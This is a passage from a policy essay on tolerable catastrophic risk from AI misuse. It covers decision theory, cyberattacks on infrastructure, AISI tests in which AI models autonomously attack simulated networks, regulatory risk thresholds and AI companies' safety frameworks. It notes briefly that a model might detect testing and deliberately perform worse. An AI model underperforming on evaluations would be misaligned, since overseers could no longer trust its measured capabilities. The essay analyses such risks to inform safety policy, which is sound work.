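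A further problem with deriving near-zero tolerance from maximin is that maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is. Suppose a friction-only policy leaves a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people, and a much stricter policy leaves a 0.01% chance of the same epidemic. The worst outcome is identical, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the stricter policy. It ranks both below a third policy that leaves the chance at 1% but halves the deaths, for example through better protective equipment. Maximin therefore supports resilience, which makes the worst case less bad, over measures that only make it less likely. A defender could reply that a 0.01% chance is too small to count as realistic, but that reply relies on a probability threshold, which maximin doesn't provide.

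Less extreme forms of worst-case reasoning can still justify more spending. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two ways to defend them. One is ambiguity aversion, which means that people who can't settle on a probability should decide as if it were unfavourable. The other is risk aversion, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Someone averse to ambiguity might plan for the top of Righetti's range for today, a 1.4% yearly chance of an epidemic. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that raises the expected toll from about 3,750 deaths a year to 35,000. It would justify spending roughly nine times as much, but not an unlimited amount, on a measure that removed a given share of the risk.

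### Keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether a government should develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Development can't be undone, so preserving the land has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, because the government can learn more before deciding whether to develop it. This holds even if the government is indifferent to risk and the possible harm is finite.

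The same reasoning applies to publishing a research finding that might help attackers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the finding is dangerous. Publishing it would be worth $10 billion if it is harmless and would cost society $100 billion if it is dangerous. A one-year review would show whether it is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit by $1 billion.

| Choice | Average net benefit |
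|---|---|
| Publish now | $4.5 billion |
| Review for a year, then publish only if harmless | $8.55 billion |
| Delay for a year, learn nothing, then publish | $3.55 billion |
| Never publish | $0 |

An analyst who compared only publishing now with never publishing would choose to publish now. The chance to learn makes waiting worth about $4 billion more than publishing now. But if nobody learns anything during the year, the delay is a waste, and a permanent ban is the worst option. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, publishing now would lose $40.5 billion on average, so a ban would be better than publishing without a review, though the review would still be better than either.

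In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turns this idea into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He sums this up as "act, then learn", meaning regulators take precautions before the evidence is complete and adjust them as it arrives. How much they should pay depends on what they might learn and what they would lose by waiting, so the principle supports a premium for caution but does not require near-zero tolerance.

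Precautions can have irreversible effects too. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment may be impossible to recover if the policy changes. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while regulators review a treatment. Quasi-option value, the value of waiting to learn more before making an irreversible choice, is a reason to delay only when a mistaken delay would be easier to correct than a mistaken action.

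In Kaivanto's model, a regulator deciding how cautious to be weighs two possible errors, blocking a safe innovation and allowing a dangerous one. The regulator should block an innovation if the expected loss from blocking it by mistake is small enough compared with the expected loss from allowing it by mistake. If the expected loss from mistakenly blocking it is large enough by comparison, the regulator should allow it, and in between it should wait and monitor. The width of that middle range depends on how well scientists can tell safe innovations from dangerous ones. If the public believes they can't tell at all, the middle range disappears, and each interest group demands that the innovation be blocked or allowed according to its own view of the losses.

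For the middle range, Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited length and size. These help only if the effects of a mistake stay inside the trial, so they can't be used to test publishing a model's weights.

Irreversibility most strongly supports caution when a lawful organisation controls the release, nobody could withdraw what it released, and a delay would produce useful evidence. A trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran can measure within weeks whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but waiting to see whether anyone wants to start an epidemic provides far less evidence.

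## Are infrastructure attacks the same kind of risk?

Infrastructure attacks happen often, so there is much more evidence about them than about engineered-pathogen attacks. Hackers have cut off electricity, fuel and phone service, tampered with water systems and disabled hospital laboratories. Most of these attacks resemble card fraud more than an epidemic, since the damage is limited and service comes back. The case for near-zero tolerance rests mainly on an attack that nobody has yet managed, which would leave a large region without power for days or weeks.

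### What past attacks did

| Attack | What it disrupted | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Power for about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies worldwide | A week at the shipping company Maersk |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A main supply of fuel to the US East Coast | About five days |
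| Kyivstar, Ukraine, 2023 | Phone service for about 24 million people | Several days for some |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Facilities in 12 states | 90 minutes at one plant |
| British power station, July 2026 | One small generator | Four days |

NotPetya, malicious software that spread between companies' computers, did more than $10 billion of damage, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Colonial Pipeline lost far less, though it paid its attackers a $4.4 million ransom.

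The 2026 attacks came during a war between Iran and the United States. Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, which relies on reporting by The Telegraph, says the water attacks caused flooding and low pressure in some places, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. At one plant, staff restored a backup and restarted within 90 minutes. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that residents there never lost their water, because the local tower usually holds two days' supply. A government source called the small British power station "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity.

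Some attacks don't interrupt service. In December 2025 hackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people, but the power and heat stayed on.

None of the attacks in the table is known to have killed anyone directly. Attacks on health services are more dangerous. In June 2024 ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay, disabled the computer systems of a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Deaths like this are easy to miss because the patient was already ill and usually several things went wrong.

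### Why the damage usually ends

Fraud was tolerable because losses were small and someone could compensate for them, one success didn't lead to others, offenders responded to obstacles, and there were enough cases to learn from. Infrastructure attacks meet some of these conditions more fully than they meet others.

The biggest difference between infrastructure attacks and engineered pathogens is how the damage spreads. A power cut in one house doesn't cause one next door. Some failures do spread, such as when malicious software copies itself or a fault in one part of a power grid overloads the parts around it. But technicians can disconnect a computer, wipe it and reload its data, and a software company can send a repair to millions of machines within a day. A spreading blackout stops once the affected part of the grid has shut down. Engineers can then restart the grid piece by piece, whereas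 there is no equivalent way to shut down and restart everything in an epidemic.

The harm from an outage depends on what people have in reserve. A water tower can cover two days, and a fuel depot often longer. Grids store little electricity, so customers lose power at once, but hospitals have generators and many phone masts have batteries. An attack drains these reserves and, if it lasts long enough, exhausts them. Patients have the least time to spare, so even a brief attack on a hospital can kill someone.

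Compensation follows the same pattern. An electricity company can refund its customers, and an insurer can pay a factory for a week of lost production, but neither can make up for a death. Even small attacks on health services therefore fail the condition.

Defenders also get plenty of practice, though they can't always use what they learn. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), the US government warned in April that Iranian-linked hackers were looking for weaknesses in industrial machines, and updated the warning days before the July attacks. Many small water companies can't afford the repairs such warnings call for. A pilot programme now sends volunteer experts to help rural plants.

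The hardest condition to judge is whether one success leads to others. Two utilities that use the same equipment or software share its flaws, so a method that works against one may work against both. In Minnesota alone, the July attackers hit more than 30 water systems within days. The incidents were minor but clearly not independent.

### $500 billion a year

Societies already absorb large losses from computer crime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 earlier estimates and builds a new one from victim surveys and security spending figures. It puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion directly, businesses lose another $200 billion, including what they spend on responding to attacks, and the remaining $100 billion is spent on defence.

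The annual total of $500 billion includes online fraud as well as hacking, so attacks on infrastructure account for only part of it. It leaves out interrupted business, stolen designs, damaged reputations and deaths. The total is less than 0.5% of the world's economic output and comes from a vast number of separate incidents. WannaCry, the worldwide ransomware outbreak of 2017, cost at most about $10 billion, or 2% of the total. Cirillo and Taleb found that epidemic deaths, by contrast, come mostly from a few huge outbreaks.

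Cybercrime and deliberate epidemics may have similar average costs. The rough means calculated earlier from Righetti's AI scenario were 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year from deliberate epidemics, or $525 billion to $700 billion at his $8.75 million a life. Cybercrime resembles the steady policy from the earlier example, and epidemics resemble the gamble, so someone can accept the risk of cybercrime and reject that of epidemics even at a similar expected cost.

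Even when losses can be absorbed, more spending on defence might still be worthwhile by Becker's rule. The data are also too poor to show whether cybercrime is getting worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites the 859,532 complaints the FBI received in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, and treats this as a lower bound. Lukosiute and her co-authors point out that AI could add $100 billion a year to losses by increasing cybercrime by a fifth, and that nobody could detect such an increase directly in the totals. An individual bank, however, can quickly see that its own losses have risen.

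The largest losses from cyber incidents seem to be growing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. The paper also mentions the 2022 ransomware attacks on Costa Rica's government, which became a national emergency.

### When could an outage become a catastrophe?

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge described a hypothetical attack on the power grid of the north-eastern United States that left 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., without electricity. According to Fortune (2015), the blackout in this scenario lasted about four days and cost $243 billion. In a worse version, with twice as many generators out of action, the cost reached $1 trillion. Some people died as health and safety systems failed, and the attack disrupted water supplies,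 ports and transport.

Lloyd's gave the scenario a benchmark likelihood of once in 200 years, but this was little more than an informed guess, made before AI could help anyone attack a network. Taken literally, it means about a 14% chance in 30 years and an average cost of $1.2 billion a year, or $5 billion for the worse version. Both costs are tiny beside $500 billion, so adding a rare blackout to the calculation hardly changes the total. Nordhaus's earthquake planner would find this reassuring.

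GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, July 2026) estimates that an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. According to the report, that would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The Ukrainian figures give a similar ratio. Six hours without power for 225,000 customers is about 1.4 million customer-hours, while a week for 100 million people is about 17 billion person-hours, some 12,000 times as many.

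The two studies imply very different costs for a blackout: about $650 per person per day from the Lloyd's figures, and about $140 from van der Merwe's. Part of the gap may come from the indirect losses that Lloyd's included.

Neither figure is an estimate of deaths. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 provides a rough guide. About 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many for days, and state officials counted 246 deaths, mostly from the cold. If those customers represent about 11 million people and deaths rise in proportion, a similar blackout affecting 100 million would kill roughly 2,000. That would be a disaster, but the average epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than a thousand times as many.

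Deaths might not rise in proportion, though. Texas could get help from outside, and most customers had power again within a week. In a much larger blackout, neighbouring regions would need the same repair crews and fuel. Services would also start to fail together. In *Integrated Infrastructure*, a Cambridge study of a hypothetical attack on the electricity network in the south and east of the UK, between 9 million and 13 million customers lose power, which disrupts transport, communications and water for 8 million to 13 million people.

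Recovery takes longest when an attack destroys equipment. Large transformers are built to order, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive. A severe solar storm can also damage transformers. In *How a blackout could put Britain four meals away from anarchy*, Britain's grid operator expects to restore power within a few hours of such a storm by rerouting electricity. According to the national risk register, recovery could take several months if transformers in remote coastal areas need replacing. Both estimates could be right, since rerouting works only if enough equipment survives.

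Many organisations can also fail at once because they depend on the same supplier. In November 2026, a daylong Microsoft outage affected millions of users, and separate failures stopped flights across the United States and interrupted bank payments. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence of an attack or of any connection between the failures. Accidents this large still show what an attacker could disrupt through a single supplier.

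War makes all of these worse, because an enemy can choose the moment when an outage would do the most harm. A former White House cyber official told NPR that one purpose of the water attacks was to show that Iran could shut off water to American military sites. So far the damage has been small. In testimony cited by Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), the US Homeland Security Secretary described Iranian attacks as historically "localized" but warned that the consequences could become devastating.

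### Why states hold back

Fear of retaliation restrains states from causing blackouts much as it restrains them from biological attacks. States face a large f in the earlier condition for when an attacker tries, pG > k + cf. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, former head of the US National Security Agency, says the United States would respond to a direct attack, and "not necessarily only in cyberspace".

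Someone acting alone has less to lose and is harder to find, so both f and c, the chance of punishment, are lower. Criminal groups fall in between. They usually want a ransom, so they respond to lower profits and a higher risk of arrest, and they gain little from a disaster that would lead several governments to pursue them.

Deterrence can therefore limit the size of an attack without preventing it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models state attackers who want to be able to shut down a large part of the US grid during a future crisis, without doing enough damage to make retaliation certain. In one of its scenarios, about a million customers lose power, around 1% of the number of people in van der Merwe's scenario.

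The attacks of July 2026 fit this pattern but don't prove it, because Iran may have held back or may have been unable to do more. Attackers also have less to fear when they expect doubt about who was responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion.

War weakens deterrence further. A country already under bombardment risks less by provoking its enemy, and it may gain more from causing a blackout. Van der Merwe finds only that states seem unwilling to launch such attacks outside active conflict. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

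If deterrence fails, other kinds of friction may not be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks security measures would probably not stop a determined and capable adversary from attacking the US grid. For less capable attackers, van der Merwe finds that the main barrier is organisational, because they would need to combine many skills and coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. He finds no single technical problem that AI would have to solve.

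### What AI did in the simulations

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated computer networks without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest, represents a company that does sensitive research.

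| AISI's report | Simulated network | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs |

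In April, a model finished The Last Ones for the first time, in three of ten runs. It got some of the way in the other seven, and the average over all ten was 22 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also records that this version failed at Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of the same model completed both, finishing The Last Ones in six of ten runs. With so few runs, the rise from three to six could easily be chance, so the first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

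These two simulations are much easier than a real attack. The networks are small and undefended, the model starts with access to them, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The lack of consequences matters a lot because the model can fail and try again. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent runs has a 66% chance of at least one success in three tries. In a real company, the first failed try might alert the staff and end the attack.

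Zero Energy removes some of these advantages. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it every time they completed a run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

The test on AISI's simulated network is still far from a test of real infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what was missing, including a security team, real users and the cloud services most companies depend on. One standard protection was switched off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that AI can reliably break into any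 well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Cooling Tower is the more relevant simulation for power and water, and it had no defenders. None of the three simulations tests whether AI can coordinate attacks on many targets, the barrier that van der Merwe considers most important. But the cost of trying has fallen. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 100 runs at that price would cost $16,800. A small group could easily afford that, and its chances of success would depend largely on how quickly the defenders noticed.

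## What chance of disaster do regulators and AI developers accept?

Safety regulators accept some risk of disaster, and in several industries they state how much. They use risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew on aviation, nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight to consider whether AI developers should have such limits too.

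In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, a failure exactly at that limit would happen about once every 20 years. An aircraft can fail in more than one way, so such failures could happen more often overall.

British nuclear regulation has two limits on the yearly risk that a plant kills a given member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it was worth, a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

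Suppose a new valve would save an average of 0.001 lives a year for 30 years, or 0.03 lives in total. At £2 million a life, the valve is worth £60,000, and Becker's rule would not justify spending more than that. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than ten times the benefit, the operator has to fit the valve unless it costs more than £600,000. ALARP requires more prevention than Becker's rule, but it still limits how much the operator has to spend. Critics say that ALARP is vague, makes companies too cautious and discourages innovation.

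Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had to decide whether to discuss risk figures in public. In a text on nuclear power stations, HSE recalls that many experts thought the figures too uncertain and too hard for people to grasp. Others said that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk. HSE published its account anyway because it thought the public ought to know how large industrial risks were and how operators controlled them. A regulator that publishes a limit accepts a risk in advance, as an air passenger does.

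### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

Regulators often set one limit for the risk to any single person and another for accidents that kill many people at once. The limits for individuals are fairly similar, and many regulators use a yearly risk of 1 in a million. The limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly chance of anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

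HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) contains a British example. HSE regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The simplest way to extend this to larger accidents is in inverse proportion, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare. For an accident that kills D people, the limit is then

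0.01 / D a year.

Dutch nuclear regulators use a steeper rule, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare. Their limit is 0.001 / D² a year, where D is the number of deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended in inverse proportion | Dutch nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |
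| 10,000 | Once in a million years | Once in 100 billion years |
| 2.5 million | Once in 250 million years | Once in 6 quadrillion years |

The inverse-proportion rule allows the same average number of deaths at every size of accident, so it is neutral between steady deaths and the gamble described earlier, while the Dutch rule treats the gamble as worse.

Both rules reflect custom at least as much as any calculation of the harm a disaster would do. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had set them by weighing costs and benefits.

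### Could the British limit apply to an epidemic?

An epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people on average. If the British limit were extended to that size, it would allow one about four times in a billion years. Righetti's estimates cover epidemics that kill 10,000 people or more, and HSE's limit also covers accidents of a given size or larger, so the two are easier to compare at 10,000 deaths. The extended limit for 10,000 deaths is 1 in a million a year. Righetti's estimate for today, 0.15% a year, is 1,500 times as high, and his estimate with more capable AI is about 10,000 times as high.

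Those ratios depend on what the limit applies to. HSE's figure is for one industrial site. If a country had 1,000 sites, each exactly at the limit, it would expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years, and one with 10,000 or more about once in 1,000 years, or 0.1% a year. Righetti's estimate for today is only 1.5 times that national total, even though it covers the whole world. Nobody has decided whether to compare the threat of a deliberate epidemic with the limit for one site or the total for a thousand.

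HSE also had much smaller accidents in mind when it set the limit, at places such as Canvey Island, a group of oil and gas installations on the Thames. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be 50,000 times larger than the accident in the criterion, and no industrial site could kill nearly that many.

Engineers can reduce the chance of an accident to one in a billion by designing a system that fails only if several independent parts fail at once. If each of three parts has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Deliberate attacks differ in a more basic way, because an attacker can look for a weakness that all three parts share, and the chances can then no longer be multiplied. A regulator can also order the operator of an industrial site to fit a valve or close down, but no single operator controls a country's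 risk of attack.

Even for industrial sites, the limit is less strict than it appears. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, HSE's policy is not to make operators reduce purely "societal" risk, the risk of many deaths at once. HSE asks operators to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. The likely death toll can still affect how much an operator has to spend. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

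The British limit therefore shows how far estimates of epidemic risk exceed what regulators expect of a single factory, but it cannot be applied directly to national policy on attacks.

### The case for risk thresholds in AI

AI developers already limit their models in other ways. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. A capability threshold is based on something a model can do, such as help a novice make a weapon. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on the harm itself would be better in principle than either, because it concerns what society cares about.

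In the proposed process, a regulator or company first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then work out how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and choose safeguards to bring it back down. After that, developers mostly test whether a model has reached that level, which is much easier than estimating deaths.

In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. If a regulator allowed AI to add no more than 0.1 points, a developer whose model gave that much help would need safeguards that stopped about 89% of the extra epidemics. But his 90% interval for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%. At the bottom of that range, AI would add nothing to his estimate for today and the model would need no safeguards, while at the top the safeguards would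 have to stop more than 99% of the extra epidemics.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them, mainly because of this uncertainty. They would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design. A developer might also have to tell its board or a regulator when the estimated risk passed a limit. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight only as the methods improved.

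There are still good reasons to set a limit. Setting it before the results come in makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Measuring cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit shows whether a company is spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a greater one. A limit on harm also leaves developers free to find cheaper safeguards.

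A company may produce a low risk estimate because its launch depends on one. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that nobody estimates the final risk directly, and having regulators check the work. They also think regulators are better placed than companies to set the limit on acceptable risk, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

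The limit also has to specify what it covers. American regulators once had separate limits for three dangers from rocket launches, each of 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a single limit of about the same total. A limit for AI similarly has to specify whether it applies to each company or to all of them together. If ten developers were each allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, together they could add about one percentage point. A company might also excuse its own risk by arguing that a competitor was about to create the same one, and the competitor could make the same argument.

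*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safety margin to allow for errors in the estimates, and favors setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now over setting better ones after a disaster. A margin makes sense, but when the estimates span a factor of almost 100, one wide enough to cover that range would rule out a great deal.

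### What companies and the law have set so far

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless they were adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by a model's abilities, its safeguards or in other ways, so they could keep the promise without naming a probability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the 12 stated how much risk it would tolerate as a level of harm combined with a probability, and none described how it had decided what was tolerable. A few did put numbers on the harm. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions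 of dollars. For misuse, xAI chose more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The scores cover only written policies, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets a much lower threshold of harm than OpenAI does. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, which the Californian definition lacks. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for breaking their own safety policies, but the law sets no common limit that they all have to meet.

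*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the policies that three leading companies had in July 2026. The table paraphrases them.

| | Lower biological threshold | Upper biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without human help | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical": plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal |
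| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it mentions expected harm, but it gives no figure for "severe". All three companies word their lower biological thresholds similarly, though this agreement may not mean much. Anthropic has said that, on a literal reading, "many models already" give the kind of help its upper threshold describes. It thinks this reading misses the dangers the policy is meant to address, and it expects to revise the text. If a model can meet a threshold's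 literal wording and the company can still decide that the threshold hasn't been crossed, the outcome depends on the company's judgement.

### A proposed common limit

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to replace this variety with minimum limits that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks, it starts from the estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide damage and divides that among ten types of attack. It then estimates how much damage a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add, depending on who could use it.

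| Who can use the model | Extra expected damage a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the parameters published | $136 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $68 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, but the comparison is loose because the law applies it to a single incident, while this calculation adds up a year of mostly small ones. Almost three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from fraud, common malware and other low-skill attacks.

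Most of the other inputs are guesses, as the paper acknowledges. The figures for safety filters and vetted access are not based on measurements, and the model leaves out any help AI gives defenders. The finding that public access would add more than $1 billion holds under large changes to these assumptions, but the finding that vetting users would be enough is much weaker because it depends on how many attackers could pass the checks.

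The proposed limit does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed a full attack on AISI's simulated company network with a fixed amount of computing power. The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run would not trigger the limit. But with the interval it uses, a single success is enough to raise the lower end above zero. The test could also miss a capable model, since one that succeeds in 25% of runs has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row and appearing to be below the limit.

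The paper proposes no currently usable limit for biological attacks. Cybersecurity researchers can check their estimates against thousands of real incidents, but nobody has observed a complete attack of the kind that biological thresholds describe. Tests of biological knowledge can't replace this missing evidence, because models already score near the top on some of them and a high score doesn't show that a person could complete the practical work.

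Anthropic's trials come closer to measuring that. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold gain the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform worse.

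The paper does suggest that, once experts had supplied better estimates, a biological limit could apply when AI doubled an attacker's chance of success, even on fairly cautious assumptions, by helping with the hardest practical stages. But a limit on doubling does not define how much risk society accepts. Doubling a yearly chance of one in a billion adds almost nothing, while doubling Righetti's estimate for today would add 3,750 expected deaths a year at his average toll. Koessler and colleagues warn against such relative measures, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

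### Releasing a model past a threshold

Passing a threshold rarely stops a release, but it usually means the developer has to add safeguards first. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks in April 2026, released it with extra protections and set up a programme to give vetted users wider access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network that month, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to pass. The company may still have taken precautions, but this policy did not require any.

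Both companies have also released models that might be past their lower biological thresholds. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached the threshold but treated it as though it had. Anthropic made a similar provisional judgement about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and kept it for Opus 4.7 a year later. Treating doubtful cases as dangerous provides a kind of safety margin, but how well it protects people depends on the safeguards the companies then apply.

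In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyberattack abilities. In an assessment of whether companies would stop when their safeguards fell short, Stelling and colleagues had credited OpenAI's earlier policy with a promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level. By releasing Astra, OpenAI implied that its safeguards were good enough. The Critical threshold describes only what a model can do, so it doesn't show how much risk remained after those safeguards.

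The remaining risk depends heavily on the last few percentage points of a safeguard's effectiveness. Suppose again that a model without safeguards would add 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Safeguards that stopped 90% of the extra epidemics would leave 90 in 100,000 a year, or nearly a 3% chance over 30 years. Safeguards that stopped 99% would leave 9 in 100,000 a year, which is 90 times the extended British limit for one site but less than a tenth of what the limit would allow across 1,000 sites. None of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues studied gave a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

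## What would near-zero tolerance require beyond friction?

Safeguards on an AI model are only one way to stop a biological attack. Raising their effectiveness from 90% to 99% may cost more than adding another obstacle elsewhere. People who favour near-zero tolerance therefore want many measures that act at different times. Some are friction, because they work before an attack succeeds. Others limit the outbreak once a pathogen is already spreading.

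### Limits on research and data

It is easier not to create a dangerous organism than to guard one forever. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, applies this idea to experiments. Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that could seriously harm society and either aims to make a biological agent more dangerous or runs a substantial risk of doing so. They also may not fund life-science research in countries the government lists as being of concern.

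If an experiment might meet the definition, an agency can fund it only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it doesn't. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

The ban is strict, but it has large gaps. It applies to federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. Purely computational research is still allowed unless it involves a listed country, institution or person. The review also leaves out experiments whose harmful outcome experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely", so the policy accepts some residual risk.

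The government set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the review body, 17 November for sending guidance to institutions, and 16 January 2027 for institutions to set up their own review committees. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work stays in force until the new system is ready.

Governments could restrict data as well as experiments. The Belfer Center proposes a federal office to oversee biological data, with tighter limits on access to the most sensitive datasets. This could keep new data away from people who would misuse it and out of AI training data, but could do little about data that others have already copied.

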